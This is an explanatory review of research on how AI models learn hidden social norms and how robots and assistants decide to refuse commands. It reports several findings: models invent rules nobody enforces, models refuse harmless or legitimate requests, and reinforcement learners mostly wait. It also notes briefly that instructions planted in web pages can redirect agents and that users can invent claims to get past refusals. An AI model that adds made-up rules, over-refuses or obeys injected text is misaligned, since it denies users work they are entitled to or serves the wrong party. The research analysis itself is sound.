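### A café with a hidden rule

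NormGym is a simulation that tests whether a model can learn a rule from how others behave and who gets punished. The model controls a newcomer on a grid laid out as a café, with up to nine other characters. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and on each turn it moves one square or waits. The café also has a hidden norm, which is one of 50 that Li and colleagues invented:

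- Access norms (12 of the 50) limit where characters may go. For example, nobody may leave through the bottom door.
- Procedure norms (11) limit how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms (11) govern shared resources. One of them requires characters in orange shirts to sit in the top-left area.

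Characters can always break the norm, but anyone who does gets a red X that everyone can see for one turn. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation, twice what it earns for reaching a goal. The other characters follow the norm, except for one who doesn't know it, so the newcomer has chances to see another character punished.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, and at each step the model writes down its current guess about the norm. It can't revise its last guess after that, and in the test it has to act on that guess in three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm, so a model can't comply by accident. Joint success means reaching both goals without breaking the norm, so a model can't succeed by standing still.

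| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, same café | All, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempts (25 norms) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

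Four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals there, so the task itself was not the obstacle for the best models.

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. Once it knew the norm, it could usually follow it, much as GPT-4.1 could in SNIC. What models learned mostly carried over to a new place, where Opus 5's score fell by only four points.

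The human figure confirms that people can solve the tasks, as Li and colleagues intended, but it does not show that an average person would beat Opus 5. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so each norm got about four attempts, and Li and colleagues reported only the best attempt at each. A fair comparison would also give each model about four attempts per norm and keep the best.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

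Li and colleagues also found that the stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models went on breaking the norm and getting punished. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after somebody else's, and hardly at all after they watched others comply.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that nobody was allowed to move within six squares of a character from another group. Other characters made 173 such moves without a penalty between steps 40 and 96, but the model didn't revise this conclusion until it was penalized itself at step 96. The human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

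Part of this pattern may come from how the test presented the evidence. According to the appendix, the prompt stated in words when the newcomer had been punished, but other characters' punishments appeared as marks in the picture. The stored record of recent steps also noted whether the newcomer had been punished. However, the main text mentions a written signal for every character, so it is unclear how much harder the others' punishments were to notice. Researchers could check whether the presentation mattered by describing every punishment in the same words and keeping all of them in memory.

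The presentation doesn't explain why models ignored compliance. Part of the explanation is that, as Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out, obeying a prohibition leaves little to observe. If nobody leaves through the bottom door, for example, the model has to detect that something did not happen.

However, the 173 moves were visible, and each was evidence against a prohibition the model had made up. A zigzag queue is visible too. Watching compliant people is therefore a good way to learn what a group allows, but not what it forbids. The models made little use of this evidence.

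An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has the same problem as a robot that learns manners by trial and error. In a simulated café, each mistake carries a 20-point penalty, but in an office, people may stop using the agent before it has learned many of their rules.

The newcomer in NormGym could rely on punishment being public and immediate, and on one character not knowing the rule. Malle, Bello and Scheutz point out that people express disapproval less often in communities where nearly everyone complies. An agent in a well-run hospital might therefore wait weeks to see anyone reprimanded, even though its developers would want it to learn in that kind of hospital.

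Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a specific task, helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. It did best when trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other characters' moves broke the norm. Joint success then rose from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 test episodes.

The model learned what it was trained to do. For example, training it only to judge other characters' moves raised its accuracy on that task from 53.4% to 79.9%. But it barely changed its guesses after seeing what others did, so it had not learned to find rules by watching. Results from a model this small can't show whether the same training would help Opus 5.

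### A group that won't explain its rule

In NormGym, the red X shows which move broke the rule. People often give less feedback and may just go quiet. Wynn and colleagues use silence as the sanction in their test. A newcomer, running on Google's small Gemma-3 4B model, discusses hard multiple-choice questions with two background agents that use GPT-5 nano. The background agents share their answers and reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows the group's hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

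Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms of this kind, such as including a star emoji, starting with "Great question!" or writing the invented word "drendal" instead of "and". The group works through 50 questions, with three rounds for each. The newcomer mostly watches the other two talk at first, then gradually takes part more. It has a good reason to learn the norm, because seeing the others' reasoning helps it answer correctly.

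With only a memory of its last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Replacing it with a Claude Sonnet model did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues then added what they call a normative module, a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four versions:

- *Direct Edit* makes the draft resemble past conversations without stating a rule.
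- *Infer + Edit* first describes the rule and then applies it.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps notes on what each background agent seems to believe and expect.
- *Contrastive* compares the group's own conversations with the newcomer's refused messages.

The modules helped considerably, but unevenly. When Gemma 4 31B rewrote the messages, they followed the norm about 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for two smaller models. Rules that required one small addition were the easiest to follow. The modules included a required check mark 79% of the time, but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. Some failures may come from trouble counting words rather than trouble finding the rule.

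When the norm was to start messages with the invented word "gramblix", one version of Direct Edit did so 62% of the time. When the required word was "zorbax", it did so less than 2% of the time. A system that had learned to look for required opening words should have managed both.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that learning norms requires added structure of this kind. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the modules are told to look for a norm or to match the group's patterns, while the newcomer's own instructions never mention a rule. The newcomer is encouraged to debate constructively and to find ways to restart the discussion if others won't engage.

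The café experiment lacks a comparison with a newcomer that has the same memory and one extra sentence telling it that the group has a hidden rule. NormGym gives some reason to think that this sentence would help a strong model. Opus 5 succeeded in more than half of its test episodes there with a short memory and a request to guess the norm, but no separate module. But the café is a different task, so this result can't show whether the sentence would help there.

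### Telling a norm from a habit

Wynn and colleagues tested whether the modules could distinguish norms from habits by giving individual background agents habits that nobody enforced. In one example, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, and the habits involved a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module identified the lightning symbol but also classified the three habits as required in every message.

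Modules that followed the norm more often generally copied more habits too. Wynn and colleagues see this as evidence that the models imitate without working out what the group enforces. They contrast the models with children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying is costly, according to a 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues.

Copying everything can still be sensible. Someone at an unfamiliar religious service may copy everything others do, even one person's nervous cough, because an extra gesture does little harm and a missing one might offend. In the debates, including an unnecessary star did almost no harm, while leaving out the required symbol meant losing access to the others' reasoning. The newcomer could have learned that the star was unnecessary only by leaving it out and risking a refusal.

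Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or reasoning in at least 12 numbered steps, so that copying these habits would use up much of the limit. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all the modules, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, whereas a selective imitator would have left out the sonnet and kept following the norm.

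This mostly answers the objection that copying was harmless. But a sonnet also makes it harder to spot a small required symbol in the same message, so some of the drop may come from failing to find the norm.

Two of the modules, Direct Edit and Infer + Edit, also lacked important evidence about which messages got refused, because they used only conversations in which the group applied the norm correctly. They could still have used the fact that both background agents followed the norm while only one had a given habit, which is the robot researchers' idea of prevalence. Contrastive and Theory of Mind did use refusals, and they copied habits somewhat less. This supports Hadfield's view that sanctions help separate norms from habits, though they did not help enough in this test.

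Li and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in NormGym. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the background characters an irrelevant habit, such as waiting after every move. The model still got a perfect score on six of the eight, and they conclude that simple imitation doesn't explain its success.

Several differences between the tests could explain this. GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than any of the models that rewrote messages in the debates, and Li and colleagues chose norms that it had already mastered. The red X also links a punishment to a single move, while "No response." could refer to anything in a message of up to 200 words. Copying a walking pattern takes extra turns, whereas adding a star to a text takes almost no effort.

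The NormGym result is also weaker evidence against copying than it seems. A newcomer that needlessly waited after every move could still reach both goals without breaking the norm and get a perfect score, so the score can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the habit. Li and colleagues also read its final guesses and report that it never mistook the habit for the norm. But according to their appendix, the pauses misled it in at least one case, where it inferred rules about queueing and right of way and missed the forbidden door.

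The final guesses in the main experiment support the same conclusion. Of the separate rules that Opus 5 stated, 43% had no basis in the true norm. In one case it described the queue correctly, then invented an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Opus 5 still had the highest score, presumably because most of the imaginary rules did not stop it from reaching its goals. In an office, such rules might lead an agent to avoid a folder it needs or ask for approvals that nobody requires.

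The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found models adding rules nobody enforced. To find out how much this depends on the model, researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol in the debates and count the habits it copies. They should also vary whether one background agent or all of them have the habit, because a habit everybody shares looks much more like a norm.

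### Whether robot methods fill the gap

In 2019, Malle, Bello and Scheutz predicted that a machine would not come to understand norms through observation alone. The results so far fit this prediction, although language models have more trouble with visible behaviour than the three researchers described. This doesn't mean that robot researchers had a better method.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of a reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They trained each version separately on each norm, with a million steps of practice instead of 200. Joint success in the café was 8.0% for one version and 12.7% for the other.

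Without penalties for violations and collisions, both versions had learned to complete almost every goal there. With the penalties, they completed only 10.7% and 16.0% of the goals, spent more than half of their steps waiting, and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the episodes. A café robot trained this way would seldom offend anyone, but it would also serve few customers.

Other robot methods look more promising. Malle, Bello and Scheutz cite algorithms by Kasenberg and Scheutz that infer explicit norms from behaviour and can detect when two norms conflict. An explicit list of possible rules would help with the mistake GPT-5.6 Sol made, because a program could remove a supposed prohibition from the list as soon as somebody broke it without being punished.

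Nobody has a complete list of an office's possible rules, but a language model could suggest candidates and ordinary software could check them against a record of what people did. Neither study tested this combination. Wynn and colleagues call for something similar, a way to work out whether the group would still have refused a message if it had lacked a particular feature.

A simpler remedy is for the agent to ask people about their norms, as travellers do abroad and as Malle, Bello and Scheutz recommend for robots. GPT-5.6 Sol did very well once it knew the norm. The newcomer in NormGym can't speak, and in the debates a question that breaks the rule gets "No response.", like any other message that breaks it. These restrictions make sense for measuring what a model can learn by itself, but developers of a workplace agent have no reason to forbid questions.

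The Norm-Learning Game goes further by having people state the missing rule when they correct a plan, so the agent doesn't have to infer it from a red X or silence. This avoids much of the problem the models struggled with, but not all of it. People may not think of a rule until somebody breaks it, and people annoyed with an agent may ignore it instead of explaining what it did wrong.

The agent also has to suspect that a rule exists before it can ask about it, so it still needs to notice when people react badly. If it asks about everything, its questions become as tiresome as constant permission prompts. Researchers could let models ask a small number of questions in NormGym, then measure how many violations each question prevents and whether models ask before breaking a rule or only after being punished.

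## How a system decides to refuse a command

An agent that has learned an office's rules may still receive an order that breaks one of them, is beyond its abilities, or comes from someone with no right to give it. Robotics researchers have written down the questions a machine should answer before it obeys. Developers of assistants instead train a model on many cases until it mostly refuses the orders it should, which makes it harder to find the reason for any particular refusal.

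### Five checks before obeying

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, list five conditions that a command should meet before a robot accepts it. They demonstrated the idea on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, by having a person tell it to walk forward while it stood at the edge of a drop.

| Condition | Question | "Walk forward" at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the robot know how to do it? | Yes, it has a stored script for moving one metre |
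| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | Yes, its legs work |
| Priority and timing | Can it do it right now? | Yes, it has no other task |
| Social role and obligation | Does its role oblige it to do this for the speaker? | Yes, the speaker is its supervisor |
| Normative permissibility | Is the action compatible with its principles? | No, the robot might fall |

The last two answers come from explicit rules. A supervisor's wishes oblige the robot to act, unless the goal is one that only an administrator can set. For permissibility, the demonstration used a single principle, which lets a robot decline any goal that might harm someone, including itself. The robot adopts a goal X only if both parts of this condition hold:

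*the robot has an obligation to do X, and it has no permission to leave X undone*

At the edge, the robot has the obligation but also has permission to leave the order undone, so it stays where it is.

The working program ran its checks in a different order from the list. It checked whether the robot knew how to walk, then checked obligation and permission together, and looked for physical obstacles only once the action had begun. As a result, the robot refused the same command twice for different reasons. The first time, it had no record of the drop, so the command passed the permission check. The walking script then switched on the sonar, which found no floor, and the robot replied that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the command, the robot's stored facts already included the drop, so the command failed the permission check and the robot objected that walking was unsafe.

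The person then promised to catch the robot. The rule linking edges to harm applies only if there is no exception, and the promise evidently counted as one. The robot said "Okay", then walked forward at the next command.

That reversal is a strength of the design. Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that a refusal usually leads people to start sorting out a misunderstanding, and a robot that gives its reason lets the speaker supply whatever was missing. But the Nao took the promise to catch it at face value, and nothing in the published exchange shows it checking whether anybody was standing close enough to do so.

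Briggs and Scheutz offered this as a proof of concept and had not yet tested it with users. They had also written the explanations for each type of failure by hand.

The obligation check is harder than the demonstration suggests. Briggs and colleagues describe a robot that follows a stranger down the street because he asks it to, and another that leaves the common area of a care home to help one resident, although its job is to stay there. In their third example, a contractor asks for one more floor plank and the robot tears a board off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to ask for a plank, but the robot obeyed in the wrong way, and a check on the command alone would have missed that.

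### When a person may overrule the machine

The promise to catch the Nao changed the facts, but a person might also accept the facts as they are and want the machine to go ahead anyway. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) works through ten examples of justified refusal and proposes when a user should be able to overrule a refusal.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
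|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | A robot with an empty battery gets an order for a sandwich | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A medical robot objects to a risky approach that the surgeon considers necessary | Yes |
| Unsafe for others | An industrial robot would endanger workers nearby | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A user tells an assistant to send phishing emails | Yes |
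| Inefficient | A robot gets an order to clean a spill that is on another robot's schedule | In an emergency |

To overrule a refusal, the user would have to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. For ethical and legal objections, Slavkovik and colleagues also want a structured dialogue about the reasons.

This is a position paper, and its categories don't always fit its own examples, such as phishing. Slavkovik and colleagues say that users must not overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders cannot consent to the risk. The same argument applies to people who would receive phishing emails, since they never agreed to the risk either, and accepting liability afterwards does not return their money.

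The treatment of danger to the user is also inconsistent. In one example, a robot guide dog refuses to cross because a driver is running a red light. According to the text, its blind owner should have no power to overrule it, but the table of reasons allows users to overrule refusals that protect only themselves. The two can be reconciled if users must understand the risk before they can overrule a refusal. The surgeon, who knows what the risky approach involves, would meet that condition, while the owner, who doesn't know the car is coming, would not.

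On timing, Briggs and Scheutz list priority as a condition but give no rule for it. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a machine compare its responsibilities and leave a task to another machine that is more responsible for it. This would suit a group of agents that share a codebase, as long as the other agent does the task.

### How an assistant comes to refuse

A language-model assistant learns when to refuse through training, not from refusals programmed one by one. Developers collect requests with the answers they want, including some refusals, and train the model to answer in the same way. People or other models then rate its answers, and further training makes the approved kind more likely. As a result, the model tends to refuse requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse, even if only in wording.

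Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public Model Spec, which separates hard rules that no developer or user can change from defaults that they can. Most of the hard rules are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause catastrophes or physical harm. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version as covering every reason for which the company intended its models to refuse.

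A system can refuse a command and still offer some help. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey developers and users except in certain categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion", which gives as much help as is safe and leaves out the dangerous part. Robot researchers have described a similar option. In one scenario from *When Robots Say No*, a supervisor asks a robot to lift a crate that is too heavy for it, and the robot can offer to fetch a dolly instead.

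The Model Spec is written mainly for people and does not describe how OpenAI trains its models. One of the company's techniques, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written policies before it answers, but OpenAI says it is not a complete solution. Training can lag behind changes to the document, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb might have learned only to avoid the word "bomb".

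In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The company says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic has a written constitution for its Claude models. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Critics can check a refusal against a specific rule. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgement, which may help in cases that nobody foresaw but makes it harder to predict what the model will refuse.

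Separate filters can block a request or an answer regardless of what the model would have done. OpenAI lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers of its products outside the model. A user may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter blocked an answer, and a developer fixing a mistaken refusal has to find out which one did.

Slavkovik and colleagues sketch three designs for machines that refuse commands. The first refuses everything on a fixed list, the second runs a series of explicit checks when a warning sign appears, and the third learns which kinds of command need those checks. A filter that blocks listed topics resembles the first design. Language-model assistants are closest to the third, but they learn from examples and ratings instead of from the results of explicit checks.

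### The five checks in an assistant

Each of the robot's questions makes sense for a language model, but the software may have no reliable way to answer it.

| Robot check | Nearest counterpart in an assistant or agent |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model's estimate of whether it can do the task well |
| Capacity | The tools, files and permissions that an agent has |
| Priority and timing | An agent's other tasks, its budget and the work of other agents |
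| Social role and obligation | The ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users |
| Normative permissibility | Hard rules, trained refusals and filters |

The closest match is between obligation and the ranking of instructions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what is left. Developers here are companies that build products on the model, and Anthropic calls them operators. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, OpenAI wants that request to outrank its default against abuse, but a hard rule outranks a request for help making a bomb. Mowshowitz finds the ranking essentially unchanged in the October 2026 version.

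The Nao's two kinds of supervisor form a similar ranking, but an administrator can order the robot to do more things than an ordinary supervisor can, whereas OpenAI's highest rules mostly forbid things. The Nao also has no obligation to do anything for a stranger, who holds no role that would create one, while an assistant routinely serves strangers.

Web pages, emails and other text that an agent comes across while working may contain instructions. These are the closest equivalent to a stranger in the street giving a robot commands, and an agent that carries them out has mistaken who can give it orders. Mowshowitz lists manipulation by third parties among the sources of risk in the new Model Spec.

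The knowledge check is the easiest one for the Nao and perhaps the hardest for an assistant. The robot looks for a stored script and says it doesn't know how if there isn't one. A language model has no comparable list of tasks. It can produce something that looks like an answer to almost any request, and models are poor at identifying which of their answers are wrong. An assistant may therefore attempt a task it should have declined, or decline one it could have done. The August 2026 version of the Model Spec gained a section on the model's capabilities and limits, according to Infobae, but a model can't use a written description to determine whether it is about to get a particular calculation wrong.

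Agents do better on capacity, because software reports many failures. If an agent tries to open a folder it doesn't have permission to access, it gets an error message, much as the Nao got a reading from its sonar. It can then give the user an accurate reason for the failure.

The contractor's plank shows why checking only the command isn't enough for agents. An agent told to free up disk space has received a reasonable order from the right person, but it might still delete a colleague's only copy of a project. To use the robot procedure for agents, developers would have to apply the obligation and permissibility checks to each planned step as well as to the original command.

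### Harmless requests and rules that don't deserve obedience

A model that learns to refuse requests because they resemble harmful ones will sometimes refuse a harmless one, such as a shop owner's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for or a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) summarises several tests that use questions like these. In one, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests.

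The models that were best at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse too much. Developers may have to accept one problem to avoid the other, but a correlation across existing models can't establish that. Pattison and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. If so, better training might change one without changing the other.

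Pattison and colleagues' own experiment concerns requests to break rules that don't deserve obedience. For example, a tenant might want to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families. The researchers divided the cases into five groups. Four covered rules imposed by an illegitimate authority, rules with unjust or absurd content, rules applied unfairly, and rules to which the user had good reason for an exception. The fifth was a control group of sound rules. They combined these groups with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs, and used a language model to write 1,290 cases. They then tested 18 model configurations from seven model families on these cases.

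Another language model judged whether each answer contained advice that the user could act on.

| | Helped break a rule that didn't deserve obedience | Helped break a sound rule |
|---|---|---|
| All models, all cases | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| All models, cases needing no dangerous knowledge | 40.4% | about 7% |
| Grok-4, all cases | 58.0% | 33.5% |

Models refused 75.4% of requests to get around undeserving rules. That figure includes deflections, in which the model offered sympathy, general information or a legal alternative but no way to do what the user asked. Some deflections may have been good advice. Telling a tenant how to file a discrimination complaint is helpful, for example, but would still count as a refusal.

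The models distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent, since they helped about six times as often when the rule was bad. Danger explains some of the remaining refusals, since the refusal rate fell to 59.6% once Pattison and colleagues excluded cases that called for knowledge with dangerous uses. Models helped most often when the authority was illegitimate (32.9%) and least often when the user claimed an exception to a valid rule (22.7%), which seems sensible.

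Models varied a great deal in how often they helped users evade undeserving rules. The five configurations of GPT-5.4 did so for between 7.7% and 10.8% of them. OpenAI's hard rules include avoiding violations of the law, which might explain some refusals in cases about governments but can't explain refusals involving the rules of a club or a landlord. Pattison and colleagues describe Grok-4 as more permissive, not more discriminating, though that depends on the measure. Grok-4 helped users evade a third of the sound rules, but its rate for undeserving rules was 24.5 percentage points higher, a slightly larger gap than the average of about 20.

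Pattison and colleagues also report that models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of these cases, and often refused anyway. They conclude that models can reason about legitimacy but do not act on it. This part of the study is weaker, because an answer counted as considering the question even if the model concluded that the rule was fine, and human reviewers found that the judge credited models with such reasoning too often. However, extended reasoning made almost no difference to how often GPT-5.4 helped (9.7% of cases with it and 9.9% without), which is consistent with their conclusion.

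A robot with Briggs and Scheutz's checks could make the same mistake for a simpler reason. The permissibility check tests whether an action violates a principle, but no step tests whether the principle is just, so the procedure would not have stopped the robot waiter from enforcing segregation.

### Explicit checks or trained refusals

Explicit checks, such as a table of norms, let people trace a refusal to its cause. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), a robot that gets an ambiguous order checks which interpretations are permissible before it asks what the person meant. If told to destroy a notebook when there are two, it replies that it can't destroy either because destroying is forbidden.

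The method can fail when the robot's information is incomplete. If only one of two vases is permissible, the robot fetches that one without asking. If the person meant a third vase that the robot couldn't see, the robot would fetch the wrong one, although its reasoning would be on record.

Briggs and colleagues argue that a system which learns behaviour from people, without storing any principles, can't cite principles to justify a decision. Assistants can, but as with their explanations of norms, the principle they cite may not be what decided the case. If an assistant says it declined because of privacy, its developers have to check by varying the request and seeing what changes the answer.

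Like the table, explicit checks cover only the cases designers anticipate. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) criticises Briggs and Scheutz's method because designers must supply every rule in advance and the robot can't learn new ones or allow for moral uncertainty. It proposes learning from human behaviour instead, on the assumption that most people behave ethically, but a system that learned this way at a segregated lunch counter would have learned to discriminate.

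Trained refusal covers far more cases than explicit rules, and no one could write a complete set of rules for an assistant that answers anything from tax questions to requests for poems. An agent's most harmful actions, however, often go through a limited number of tools. Ordinary software could check who asked for a payment and whether that person may approve it, and leave other decisions to the model. Developers would then have a clear record for the actions where they most need one. These checks would not help with harm done through a tool that everyone is allowed to use, such as email.

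### Users who want to defeat the refusal

Robot studies have seldom tested refusals against people determined to get around them. In the protest experiments that Briggs and colleagues describe, participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of cans, and it objected to destroying one of them. A hidden person controlled the robot, so no program had to decide whether to object. By design, the robot gave in after three repeated requests. This was reasonable in a study of how people react to an objection, but an assistant that did the same would have no effective refusals. Anyone who discovered the limit could share it online, and millions of people could then exploit it.

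Chat users can make many claims that work like the promise to catch the Nao. A user may claim to be a nurse, to own the account in question or to be running a safety test. Such claims are often true, and an assistant that ignored them all would fail to help many legitimate users. But a user can invent a claim in seconds and try another if it fails. A passage of the October 2026 Model Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, addresses one version of this problem by directing the model to treat side effects as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

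This complicates the lesson of *Blind Refusal*. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases in which the injustice was obvious from the user's account, and the model had no other information. If developers train models to help whenever a rule sounds unjust, people who want to evade a sound rule will learn to describe it as unjust. Ignoring users' claims of injustice would prevent this manipulation, but it would be unfair to honest users.

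How much evidence a machine should require could depend on who gets hurt if the claim is false. If nobody catches the Nao, its owner has a broken robot. If a tenant lies about a landlord's ban on guests, the landlord is slightly annoyed, so the assistant can believe the tenant without proof. A false claim to own a bank account could cost someone else their savings, so an agent should require a login or confirmation from the bank. Slavkovik and colleagues' demand for proof of authority suits the bank case well, because an agent's software can verify a login without relying on the model to judge whether the user is telling the truth.

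## How a refusal is worded and what it does to people

The wording of a machine's refusal can affect what people think of the requested act as well as the machine. A machine can even give the wrong impression before it refuses. Many robots that receive an ambiguous order ask what the person means before they check whether the order is acceptable. In an example from *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, a person tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether they mean Alice or Bob. People normally ask only for information they need, so the question suggests that the robot is willing to punch one of them. If it then refuses to punch Alice, it still hasn't ruled out punching Bob.

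### A question that implies willingness

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Jackson and Williams (2019) tested whether such a question changes what people consider right. They analysed answers from 58 Americans who took part online. Participants first watched a video of the robot Pepper in a laboratory where a computer had been running an experiment all night. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

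In a second video, a person told Pepper to knock over "the computer" or, in the control group's version, to inspect it. In both versions, Pepper asked whether to do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. Participants then answered the two questions again.

At first, participants rated knocking over a computer as clearly wrong, at about 2 on average. After the second video, ratings rose more in the group that had heard the order to knock one over. The groups differed by about one standard deviation on both questions, which is a large effect, but each group had only 29 people. For participants' own views, the plausible range was about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

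Nobody in this experiment saw a refusal. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the order itself may have changed people's minds, since hearing somebody casually ask for something makes it seem more acceptable. They also don't know what participants inferred. Some may have decided that damaging equipment is fine, and others that these computers were less important than they looked. Only the first conclusion would mean that the norm against damaging equipment had weakened, because someone who thinks a computer is scrap can still believe that people should leave working ones alone.

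The experiment in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* removed the first of these problems by using the same request in both versions, so the request can't explain any difference between them. In the videos, a person alone in an office asked Pepper to steal the cash box. Pepper either asked whether they meant the green one or the red one, or replied that it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden.

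The 80 participants considered the theft less permissible if they had seen Pepper refuse than if they had seen it ask a question. The data were about 19 times as likely if the refusal lowered these ratings as if the two replies had the same effect. There was far stronger evidence that the refusal changed what participants thought Pepper would permit, which is unsurprising because they had just seen it refuse. However, participants gave no ratings before the video, and there was no version in which Pepper stayed silent, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm without the question weakening it.

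This research is relevant to agents because they often stop to ask for details. An agent told to delete a colleague's folder might ask whether to delete the backups too, and the user could reasonably take the question as a sign that deleting the folder is acceptable. A language model doesn't follow a fixed order of steps as the robot software does, but it may still ask about the backups without objecting to the deletion. Checking what is permissible before asking, as the robot with the two notebooks did, should therefore help agents too.

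### Milder and harsher refusals

A refusal on moral grounds also expresses disapproval of what the person wanted. Politeness theory calls this a threat to the person's "face", the self-image they want others to respect. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that the threat should be proportional to the offence.

Researchers showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship, a game in which each player hides ships from the other. When one student left to take a phone call, the other asked Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper either asked whether the student should be making such a request or said that they shouldn't and that it was wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

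| | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a hint | About harsh enough; no clear change in liking | Too harsh; liking fell |
| Request to look in the wallet | Perhaps not harsh enough; no clear change in liking | About harsh enough; no clear change in liking |

People liked the robot less when its refusal was too harsh, but not when it was too mild. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of mildness.

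The evidence that people's liking for a robot depends on whether its rebuke is proportionate to the request is weaker than the table suggests. If proportion mattered, a rebuke should reduce liking more after a minor request than after a serious one. A statistical model that allowed for this difference fitted the likeability ratings slightly less well than one in which a rebuke had the same effect after either request. A rebuke may therefore make a robot somewhat less likeable regardless of how serious the request is.

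Pepper's wording did not meaningfully change how permissible people considered the requests. The mild reply was a question, like the one about the computers, but it did not imply that Pepper was willing to help. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this is why the mild reply did not make the requests seem more acceptable. If they are right, designers can soften a refusal without weakening a norm, as long as it remains clear that the machine won't comply.

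### Which reason to give

Sometimes a machine has both a moral and a practical reason to refuse an order. Hanson and colleagues showed 97 people videos of a Nao robot standing between a sleeping woman and a person who told it to push, drop or throw a cup onto her. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, which made nine possible orders that varied in how wrong they were and how hard they were for the robot to carry out. Each participant saw three of the orders, watched four possible refusals of each, and chose the refusal they preferred.

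| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Inability only | 13 |

The moral reason appeared in 89% of the refusals that participants chose. Participants were about as likely to want it for the empty cup as for the hot coffee, and the difficulty of the action made no clear difference either. Hanson and colleagues conclude that robots should always state the moral reason and mention inability only in some cases.

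Inability is a poor reason to give for refusing because it implies that the robot would throw the coffee if it could aim better. This is a practical problem for agents. If a user asks an agent to read a colleague's email and the agent replies only that it has no access to the mailbox, the user may look for the password.

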